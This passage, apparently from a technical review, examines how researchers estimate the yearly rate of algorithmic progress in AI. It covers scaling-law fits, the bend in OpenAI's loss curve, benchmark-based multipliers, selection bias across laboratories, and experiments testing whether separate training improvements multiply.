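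Ho and colleagues also start from a scaling law of this family to estimate the progress of published models. Outsiders cannot complete the first step for OpenAI's series because they have neither the test text nor a set of reference models, so they can only try different values. The table shows the third step for the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, with values of E and γ chosen for illustration. The floor has to be below 0.68 if Pachocki's expectations are realistic.

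| Assumed floor E | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 times | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.4 | 33 times | 5.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.6 | 745 times | 27 times | 9.1 times |

The same two losses can therefore represent less than a doubling of effective compute or an increase of almost three orders of magnitude. The exponent has a large effect because the ratio of the distances is raised to the power 1/γ, so halving γ squares the answer. Raising the floor shrinks both distances, but the newer model's shrinks by a larger proportion, so the ratio increases. A higher floor also makes the answer more sensitive to small errors in the loss. In the bottom left cell, changing the newer loss from 0.76 to 0.77 reduces the answer from 745 to about 400.

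Published fits do not narrow the range much. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 without a floor, which would imply a 37-fold gain. Chudnovsky and colleagues found 0.317 with a floor of 2.365, but that floor is for their own test text and is far above every loss in OpenAI's series. A forecaster also cannot combine the exponent from one paper with the floor from another, because the two are fitted together and assuming a lower floor usually produces a smaller exponent.

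The fourth step needs the training compute of each model, but the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. The middle cell gives a factor of 5.7. If the newer model used the same compute as GPT-4, better methods and data account for the whole factor. If it used ten times as much, the multiplier for methods and data is 0.57, and the newer methods were worse than GPT-4's at predicting this particular text.

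The ratio between the two periods' growth rates depends much less on the assumed floor and exponent than either rate does. Starting from a loss of 0.91, with a floor of 0.4 and an exponent of 0.2, METR's slopes correspond to effective compute growing 1.25 times a year before the break and 6.2 times a year after it. With a floor of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.1, the figures are 2.1 and about 1,100. With no floor and an exponent of 0.3, they are 1.1 and 1.9. Measured in OOMs, the pace increases by a factor of about 8 to 10 in each case, because the exponent cancels out of the ratio. The data are therefore good evidence that the pace on this test changed greatly, but they don't reliably show how fast effective compute was growing at any time.

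The slow period conflicts with Aschenbrenner's count. He expected base models to gain about 1 OOM of effective compute a year, but the three examples give between 0.04 and 0.32 before the break. With a floor of 0.6, the exponent would have to be about 0.03 to give 1 OOM a year. Either OpenAI's base models fell well behind his forecast between 2023 and 2025, or the series understates their progress, perhaps because some of the later models were smaller than GPT-4 or because the test does not correct for a change of tokenizer.

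### Why the loss curve bent

One explanation is that research became faster, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Mowshowitz takes the published losses as further evidence that progress is accelerating. If so, the steep line should continue, because faster research would keep producing better models.

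A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic account in *gw's Shortform*, noting that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to METR's break. On this account, ordinary research continued through 2024 and 2025, but its results did not show up in the loss curve until OpenAI solved its pretraining problems. Such a backlog produces a steep drop in loss, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

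The second part of the same account concerns compute. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it could do so again, it had a good deal of unused capacity. By gw's estimate, the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are long enough for a large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The plot that Raschka asks for would make the role of compute easy to check. If scaling were the whole cause, the newer models would lie further to the right on the old curve of loss against training FLOP.

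The test could also be responsible for some of the bend. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI says the set of held-out code is small. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's results count somewhat against this, since his estimate hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, though he tested only open-weight models. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens are longer on average, they raise the loss per token, which would hide some of the progress made after GPT-4 and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. This would not explain the drop in 2026.

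These explanations are compatible, and the backlog and the extra compute probably go together. The timing of Spud makes gw's account the most specific. If that account is right, anyone who extends the slope of 0.156 a year is assuming that OpenAI will find another two years of stored-up progress every few months.

### Why capability indices did not bend with it

ECI shows no comparable break in 2026, though it had one earlier. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best described the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher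 and improved two to three times as fast.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best, showing no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, which allow models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in slope could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate draw mainly on programming and mathematics, and if they share a bias, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability* raises the possibility that a common measurement artifact explains the acceleration in both ECI and time horizon.

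In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models were then the best available. The growth rate of Anthropic's ECI scores did not change that year, but it about doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was making the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. The two measures of OpenAI's progress therefore changed pace in different years. Its ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, when the loss of its base models was nearly flat. That loss began falling faster in 2026, while ECI continued on its trend.

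OpenAI's loss data depart from their trend, but ECI and METR's capability measure MCI do not. On December 5, 2026, METR researchers suggested that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. They published the idea as a research note, a format METR reserves for rough updates and speculation. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports on it in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

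Loss measures a single guess at the next token, and as Pachocki's post points out, step-by-step reasoning does not improve it. Benchmark scores depend on what a model produces after thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a model that uses those tokens well can outscore one with a lower loss. That would explain why scores improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 and loss did not. For the hypothesis to hold in 2026 as well, gains from the use of output tokens must have slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining picked up, because otherwise the index would have bent upward again. Researchers could check this by giving old and new models the same range of token limits and comparing how much each one's score improves as the limit rises.

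## Estimating the yearly multiplier from records of past models

Once forecasters have chosen a measure of capability, they need to estimate how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level. Most published estimates come from records of models that developers trained for their own purposes. For each model, an analyst needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of training compute. Few records are usable, because developers often keep their training compute secret and old benchmarks become too easy to show differences between new models.

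Some analysts pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen. Others fit a formula that predicts a model's score from its compute and its date, and count the effect of the date as software progress. Their central estimates of the yearly multiplier range from less than 2 to 20. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60.

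### Following one level of capability

The fixed-capability calculation needs little theory. The analyst lists the models that reach the chosen level, in order of release, and keeps only those that used less compute than every model before them. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. If the line falls by half an order of magnitude a year, the yearly multiplier is 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

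Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. When they trained AlexNet, its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet. They then trained later designs, mostly from public code, until each one matched that score. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. A halving time of H months corresponds to a yearly multiplier of 2^(12/H), which is 1.7 here.

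Small choices in training affect the measured gain. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment to the newer networks during training. This often made those networks look 2 to 4 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, though it hardly affected their final accuracy.

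The choice of performance level matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach several levels of accuracy on ImageNet halves. At 60% accuracy, it halves every 7.7 months, a yearly multiplier of about 3. At 88%, it halves every 0.67 months, which would be a yearly multiplier of about 250,000. An early method can reach a low accuracy with more compute, so the measured advantage of newer methods is modest. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a high accuracy, in which case nearly all the improvement counts as algorithmic progress.

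Language models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Ho and colleagues looked for models that matched three earlier ones at predicting text. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, to match Gopher every 6.9 months, and to match Megatron-LM, an early Nvidia model, every 14.9 months. These rates are equivalent to yearly multipliers of 4.1, 3.3 and 1.7. Ho and colleagues treated this comparison as a check and based their main estimate on a fitted formula.

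### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Economists measure productivity growth as the growth in output that additional labor and capital do not explain, which they call the Solow residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that estimates of algorithmic progress usually work the same way. The analyst works out how much improvement the growth in training compute should have produced, and attributes the rest to software.

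Erdil and Besiroglu applied this approach to image recognition, adding a time term to a scaling law. They found that the compute requirement halves about every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Hernandez and Brown had estimated 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to AlexNet's accuracy being easy to reach by later standards.

Ho and colleagues extended the method to language, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and three standard test texts. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and let both of its penalties shrink as time passes:

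L = A·e^(−aT)/N^α + B·e^(−bT)/D^β

N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and T the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and b describe how fast better software reduces each penalty. The formula omits the floor E because it could not be estimated well from the data and adding it made little difference to the result.

The yearly multiplier follows from asking what a developer would have to do to get a year's progress without better software. Over one year, software progress multiplies the second penalty by e^(−b). To get the same reduction from more text, the developer would have to multiply D by a factor x for which x^(−β) = e^(−b). The solution is x = e^(b/β), so b/β is the growth rate of "effective data". By the same argument, a/α is the growth rate of effective parameters. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two factors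 multiply:

yearly multiplier = e^(a/α + b/β)

In the published fit, b/β is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90, and a/α is 0.004/0.068, or 0.06. They sum to 0.96, which gives a yearly multiplier of e^0.96, or 2.6, and a halving time of ln 2/0.96 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a halving time of 8.4 months, the median when they repeat the fit on resampled data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a multiplier of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. This estimate is still a standard figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives "roughly 2-6x per year", based on a 2024 study, and many forecasters round the central estimate to 3.

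The split between data and parameters is much less certain than the total. Neither a nor b is statistically significant on its own. When a resampled fit gives a high value for one, it tends to give a low value for the other, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. The figures of 0.90 and 0.06 are therefore poor evidence that most progress came from using data better.

The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants and kept one that predicted held-out models well (R² of about 0.91). Combining the ten best variants gives a similar median doubling time, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Doubling every 1.5 months would be a 256-fold gain every year. They also tested several cutoff years to see whether progress had sped up. The pace looked clearly faster after the start of 2017, but the other cutoffs showed only small differences.

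Extending the rate over many years is also risky. It implies that algorithmic improvements from 2014 to 2023 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. This may be because early researchers never trained language models with enormous budgets, but it still leaves the cumulative figure unsupported by direct observation.

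### Newer estimates and their ranges

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and four colleagues, replaces loss with the capability scores behind ECI. Its formula for a model's score is:

score = k ln C + q

C is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and q is the quality of the software. The researchers estimated k within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 model families, because models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated q for the most capable models over time and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

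The estimates differ widely across the three families: 5 for Llama, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. Each family has only four models. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, changing it from 0.20 (Llama 2) to 0.12 (Llama 3.1) raises the result from 4.4 to 12, even if q grows at the same rate.

The paper also includes other estimates from the same scores. An ordinary least squares regression on both compute and date gives a multiplier of 20 a year. Estimating k from all models at once, without a term for the date, gives only 2.7. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so it is hard to tell which raised their scores. Leaving out the date attributes some of the software's contribution to compute, which makes k too large and the multiplier too small. Following fixed levels of capability gives a median of 10.

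Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon. They also started with families of models that share a recipe, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and measured how the horizon lengthens as compute grows. In their formula, the growth rate of the horizon equals this slope times the sum of the growth rates of compute and software. They took the growth of the horizon and of compute from historical data and solved for software progress, which came to about 3.5 times a year.

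Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed scores on the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression has separate terms for compute, period of release and developer. From the first period to the last, progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly multiplier is about 3.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the gain from the falling price of running open-weight models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it finds a gain of 3.2 times a year at a fixed score on the science test GPQA Diamond. Like other evidence from prices, this supports the training estimates only indirectly.

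The table converts all the main estimates to yearly multipliers. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate comes from a list in Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI, and the last row is Ho's own guess from that article.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition, fixed level | 1.7 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image recognition, time term | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
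| Ho and colleagues | loss on text, time term | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | capability scores, slope within families | 6 | 1 to 50 across families |
| Same paper, least squares | capability scores, time term | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Same paper, direct observation | capability scores, fixed levels | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 across levels |
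| Scher | fixed levels | 16 (median) | own overall guess 20, with 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizon, slope within families | 3.5 (3 in Ho's list) | 2 to 40 (95%, from Ho's list) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, period and developer terms | about 3.5 | none given |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | prices of open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
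| Anson Ho's guess | judgment, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The intervals are not comparable, because some describe sampling error within one formula and others describe the spread between families or levels. The central estimates also differ in scope, since Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, while the estimates from benchmark scores and time horizon include some post-training gains. The measured rates are based on data from 2025 or earlier, before the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall seven times as fast.

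### How two similar models can imply an absurd rate

GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A gain of r over t years is r^(1/t) a year, so a fivefold gain in one month implies software progress of 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year. The same gain over two years would imply 2.2 times a year.

The two companies probably differed in efficiency all along, or xAI used more compute than it needed to. Either is much more likely than the field becoming five times more efficient in a month. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites this pair as a warning about its own fixed-level method. A careful analyst would exclude the pair, but similar accidents are harder to spot when a line is fitted to four or five models. At one of the levels in Scher's analysis, the estimated gain is 30,000 times a year.

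The ten levels in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show how unstable the slopes are. Each level is a band of capability 0.3 units wide. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives a multiplier of 300 a year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10, even though they share two-thirds of their range. Ho prefers the median, which a few extreme values cannot move far. But overlapping bands contain many of the same models, so the ten slopes carry much less information than ten independent measurements would.

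The method is also more sensitive to underestimates of a model's compute than to overestimates. At each level it keeps the model that has used the least compute so far, so a model with an underestimated figure can become the record against which other models are compared. An overestimate usually has no effect because the model drops out, unless it was the first to reach that level.

### When laboratories differ in quality

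Fitting a formula with a time term uses many more models than comparing pairs does, so one unusual pair affects the estimate less. But the formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction.

The argument is easiest to follow with data alone, ignoring the penalty for a finite number of parameters. Let ε be how much better a laboratory uses its data than is typical for the date, on a logarithmic scale. The true relation is then:

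ln L = constant − β ln D − bT − βε

The analyst cannot see ε and fits only the terms in D and T. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to the amount of data. But suppose that laboratories with unusually large data sets also tend to have unusually good or bad methods. If typical data sets grow at a rate g, one can write ε = s(ln D − gT), where s is positive if users of more data have better methods and negative if they have worse ones. Substituting this gives:

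ln L = constant − β(1 + s) ln D − (b − βsg)T

The analyst therefore estimates β(1 + s) instead of β, and b − βsg instead of b. If r is the true rate b/β, the estimated rate is:

(r − sg)/(1 + s)

Suppose r and g are both 1, so that data efficiency and data set size each grow by a factor of 2.7 a year. If s is 0.25, the estimated rate is 0.6, or a factor of 1.8 a year. If s is −0.25, the estimate is 1.67, or a factor of 5.3 a year. These errors are large, even though the relation between data and quality is modest. With s at −0.25, a laboratory with ten times the usual amount of data uses it a little over half as well as others do.

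Whitfill gives reasons why the correlation between algorithmic quality and data size could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest data sets may also have the best engineers, in which case the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to the data and underestimates progress. But a company with excellent algorithms may be able to release the leading model without much data, while a competitor with weaker algorithms compensates by using more. The fit then underestimates how much data helps and overestimates progress. In a simulation with the dates and data sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, the fit estimated true progress of 45% a year as 16.5% when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these numbers depend on how much quality varies.

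The suggested ninefold error comes from comparing exponents. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed have found β to be about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. If the time coefficient b of 0.036 is right and only β is wrong, the growth rate b/β falls ninefold, from 0.90 to about 0.10. Data efficiency would then grow by a factor of 1.1 a year instead of 2.5. Ho called this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

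Selection probably explains only part of that difference. To turn 0.37 into 0.04, s would have to be about −0.9. With s that low, the formula for the time coefficient gives a negative true b if training sets grow by more than about 12% a year. They have grown much faster than that, so methods would have to have got worse over the decade. Ho and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and scaling laws with small and large exponents look much alike over much of that range. Whitfill also calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

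There is good evidence that quality varies between laboratories. Mertens and colleagues found that, for the same compute and period of release, Microsoft's models performed as though they had about 60 times as much compute as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's as though they had 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied within companies, with models at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Developers of larger models appeared somewhat less efficient, which would make s negative and the usual estimates too high, but the relation was not statistically significant.

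Their regression reduces the problem by giving each major developer its own term, which removes lasting differences between companies. The estimated rate of progress is still about 3.5× per year, which is evidence against a ninefold error in the growth rate, at least for recent years. But a single term per company cannot correct for a company using its best methods mainly in its smallest or largest models, which may happen. It is more reliable to choose the compute and the algorithm independently of each other, which requires training models for the purpose.

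### Catching up is different from moving the frontier

Estimates disagree partly because they combine two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Frontier progress is how much a developer already using the largest compute budgets gains from better software. The two rates are the same if the curves of capability against compute are parallel, as the basic definition of effective compute assumes. Otherwise they can differ widely.

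In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the major developers needed 50 times less compute in March 2025 than in January 2023 to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Over those 26 months, these reductions work out to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. Yet the most capable models improved mainly because they were larger. Training compute at the frontier rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, and scaling accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start and 88% at the end. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, was relatively inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

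*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a larger role for software at the frontier. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and better software alone would have raised it by about 0.3. If compute grew fivefold a year, a k of 0.168 gives another 0.27 units, which is close to the remainder. Software would then have supplied about half of the improvement. The studies use different tests and samples, so we can't tell from them whether software's share is nearer a half or a tenth. Neither share can be worked out from the fall in the compute needed to match an old model.

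Catching up to an existing capability is often faster than advancing the frontier. Later developers know that the capability is possible, may know how someone achieved it, and can use distillation, while a developer at the frontier has none of these advantages. But the catch-up rate can also underestimate progress at the frontier. If a new method saves more in larger training runs, its effect on a small model understates its effect at the frontier. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

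A forecast of what the most capable models will be able to do, such as Aschenbrenner's, should multiply the growth of the largest training runs by the frontier rate, which is the gain that better software brings to runs of that size. This gain is difficult to observe because nobody has trained a model with 2023 methods and a 2026 budget.

The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating when many more developers will be able to train a model with some existing capability. *The Closing Window* uses algorithmic progress in this way. If a government restricts training runs above some amount of compute, it has to lower the threshold as training a model with the same dangerous capability takes less compute. At some point the training could fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and a limit on compute would no longer work. The estimate of 60 times a year is alarming in this context, but multiplying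 it by the growth of the largest training runs would greatly overstate how fast the frontier is moving.

### Why "several times a year" remains plausible

Ho concludes that the evidence "looks pretty shoddy" but still supports progress of several times a year, partly because different approaches all give fast rates, which he doubts is a coincidence. The agreement between loss, benchmark scores and time horizon is reassuring because an error specific to one measure would not appear in the others. It would be more convincing if the studies were more independent. Several use the same model families and training-compute estimates, and nearly all are exposed to the selection problem in some form.

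His other reasons rely less on these regressions. The rates are consistent with those from image recognition, where better data on compute are available, and with what leading companies report, including Amodei's figure of about 4 times a year. Ho also compares GPT-3 directly with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, he converts the difference into a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Because the models are about five years apart, an error of a factor of 10 in the total gain would change the yearly multiplier by a factor of only about 1.6.

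Developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks could make progress look faster than it is. Ho expects the true rate to be only a little lower than the estimate as a result, since models also improve on tasks they were not trained for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this effect by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

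Ho's best guess of 10 times a year is higher than most of the measured rates because it also covers post-training, for which there is little public data on compute. He says the guess might change from one day to the next. A tenfold gain every year would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this strange because the two models' designs do not look different enough. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data and from a few changes that save more compute in larger training runs. A fitted time term cannot separate these from a steady stream of new algorithms.

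## Retraining old methods to see whether gains multiply

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by training an old and a new method side by side.

Developers do this routinely before a large training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models. Beam's developers train a baseline recipe at each size and fit a scaling law to the losses. They then make one change to the model or the data, retrain at each size, and use the baseline's scaling law to convert the new losses into compute, as Chudnovsky and colleagues did. They keep a change if it reliably saves compute across the sizes without making training less stable or lowering the model's scores on other evaluations.

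Such tests give one multiplier per change. Multiplying them together gives an estimate of the total gain, which researchers can check only by also training a model with all the changes combined.

### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran this check on a "modern" transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. That took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP (using C ≈ 6ND), and Chinchilla used nearly 400 million times as much. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every altered model could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so all of these models predict text poorly.

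The latest version of their paper, which revises the 2025 figures, gives these gains:

| Newer component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each main computation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
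| Cosine schedule for the size of training adjustments | Inverse square-root schedule | below 1.05 |

They then reverted all of these components at once to create a "Retro" transformer, similar to the original design of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one. The measured gain was 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Here the separate gains predict a total of 21.7, and the measured total was 7.9. (Another passage in the paper gives 16.7 and 6.3, which is nearly the same ratio.)

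The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence. The step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both totals (21.7 / 3.55 = 6.1 and 7.9 / 1.33 = 5.9), so nearly all of the overestimate comes from the later changes to the transformer.

The size of that overestimate is also uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from scaling laws fitted to many runs. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, they found a gain of 2.7, which would make the prediction of 3.55 too high by a factor of only 1.3.

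Uneven tuning may also have contributed. Results depend strongly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The researchers normally tried three learning rates for each single reversion, but eight at each of eleven model sizes for the complete recipes. If a model is poorly tuned, the component it lacks looks more valuable than it is. These errors compound when the gains are multiplied, so four gains that are each 10% too high give a product that is 46% too high.

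### Why separate gains overlap

Gains overlap when two changes fix the same problem. The original transformer applied normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, after each main computation. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that this makes the gradients near the output very large when training begins. Gradients are the calculated directions and sizes of the changes to the parameters, and large ones make training unstable when combined with a high learning rate.

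One solution is warm-up, which means starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it gradually. On a German-to-English translation task, a model trained without warm-up scored about 8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while models trained with it scored around 34. The other solution is to move the normalization before the computation, which keeps the gradients moderate from the start. Xiong and colleagues found that models with this design trained well without warm-up. If researchers added each fix separately to a recipe that had neither, both would appear to produce a large gain, but multiplying those gains would count the same improvement twice because both fixes solve the same problem.

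Gundlach and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, by removing components from a new recipe. If a recipe contains two fixes for one problem, removing either does little harm because the other still works. Multiplying the separate gains would then underestimate the combined gain, but in their experiments it overestimated it. They suggest instead that an old component may perform worse in a new training recipe than in its original one because it doesn't fit the parts around it, much as a Ford Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

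The table shows both cases with invented numbers, in units of the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

| | Two fixes for one problem | Two components that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 100 | 100 |
| Only change A | 50 | 100 |
| Only change B | 50 | 100 |
| Both changes | 50 | 50 |
| True combined gain | 2 | 2 |
| Product from adding each to the old recipe | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
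| Product from removing each from the new recipe | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The two errors are always exactly opposite when there are only two changes. Let C₀ be the compute that the old recipe needs, C_A and C_B the compute with one change, and C_AB the compute with both. Adding each change separately gives a product of C₀²/(C_A C_B), and removing each separately gives C_A C_B/C_AB². Multiplying these together gives:

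(C₀/C_AB)²

Multiplying the two products together gives the square of the true gain, so if one procedure overestimates the gain by some factor, the other underestimates it by the same factor. If the two products agree, the gains multiply. With three or more changes, the relation is no longer exact.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added changes to an older recipe and found that their gains nearly multiplied. In a model with about 50 million parameters, layer normalization gave a multiplier of 1.84, rotary encoding 1.87, and FlashAttention 1.06. The product is 3.65, and the measured gain from all three together was 3.48. In a model with about 110 million parameters, the product was 1.92 and the measured gain 1.80. FlashAttention performs the same calculation faster and should not change the loss, so its apparent 6% gain is probably noise, and the 5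 to 6% shortfalls from the products could be noise too.

*Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (2025) reports a much stronger overlap. Two changes sped up training by 1.61 and 2.26 times separately, which multiplies to 3.64, but by only 1.71 times together, less than the better change alone. The combination also ended 2.4 percentage points below the baseline's accuracy, so the speedups are not true compute multipliers. Still, the contrast with Sanderson's results suggests that the size of the overlap depends on the changes, so no standard discount will correct a product of separate gains.

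### Measuring each gain on top of the last

Gains multiply by definition if each is measured against a recipe that already includes all the earlier ones, since (C₀/C_A) × (C_A/C_AB) = C₀/C_AB. The NanoGPT speedrun produces gains of this kind. It is a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and each record builds on the code of earlier ones. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

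METR also split the 31-fold speedup according to where the ideas came from. Existing techniques contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0, and inventions made for the speedrun 1.6. These multiply to 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. But each idea's credit depends on when it was tried. If two ideas fix the same problem, whichever came first gets most of the credit. The total is still sound, but an idea's share of it can't be applied to a different recipe. The record also leaves out ideas that failed.

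The competition measures time rather than the operations that effective compute counts, but the difference is small here. In a follow-up to his team's paper, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, and that other improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

### Crossing yearly recipes with yearly data

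Patel and Han tested whether gains from better model recipes multiply with gains from better data. They chose a published model recipe and a public training data set for each year from 2019 (GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText) to 2025 (OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb), and trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To estimate compute multipliers, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or data set matched the older one's benchmark score.

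At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, and found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years (1.57⁶). If the separate gains multiplied, the total would be about 44 (12.0 × 3.7).

| | Yearly multiplier | One-standard-deviation range | Over six years |
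|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7 |
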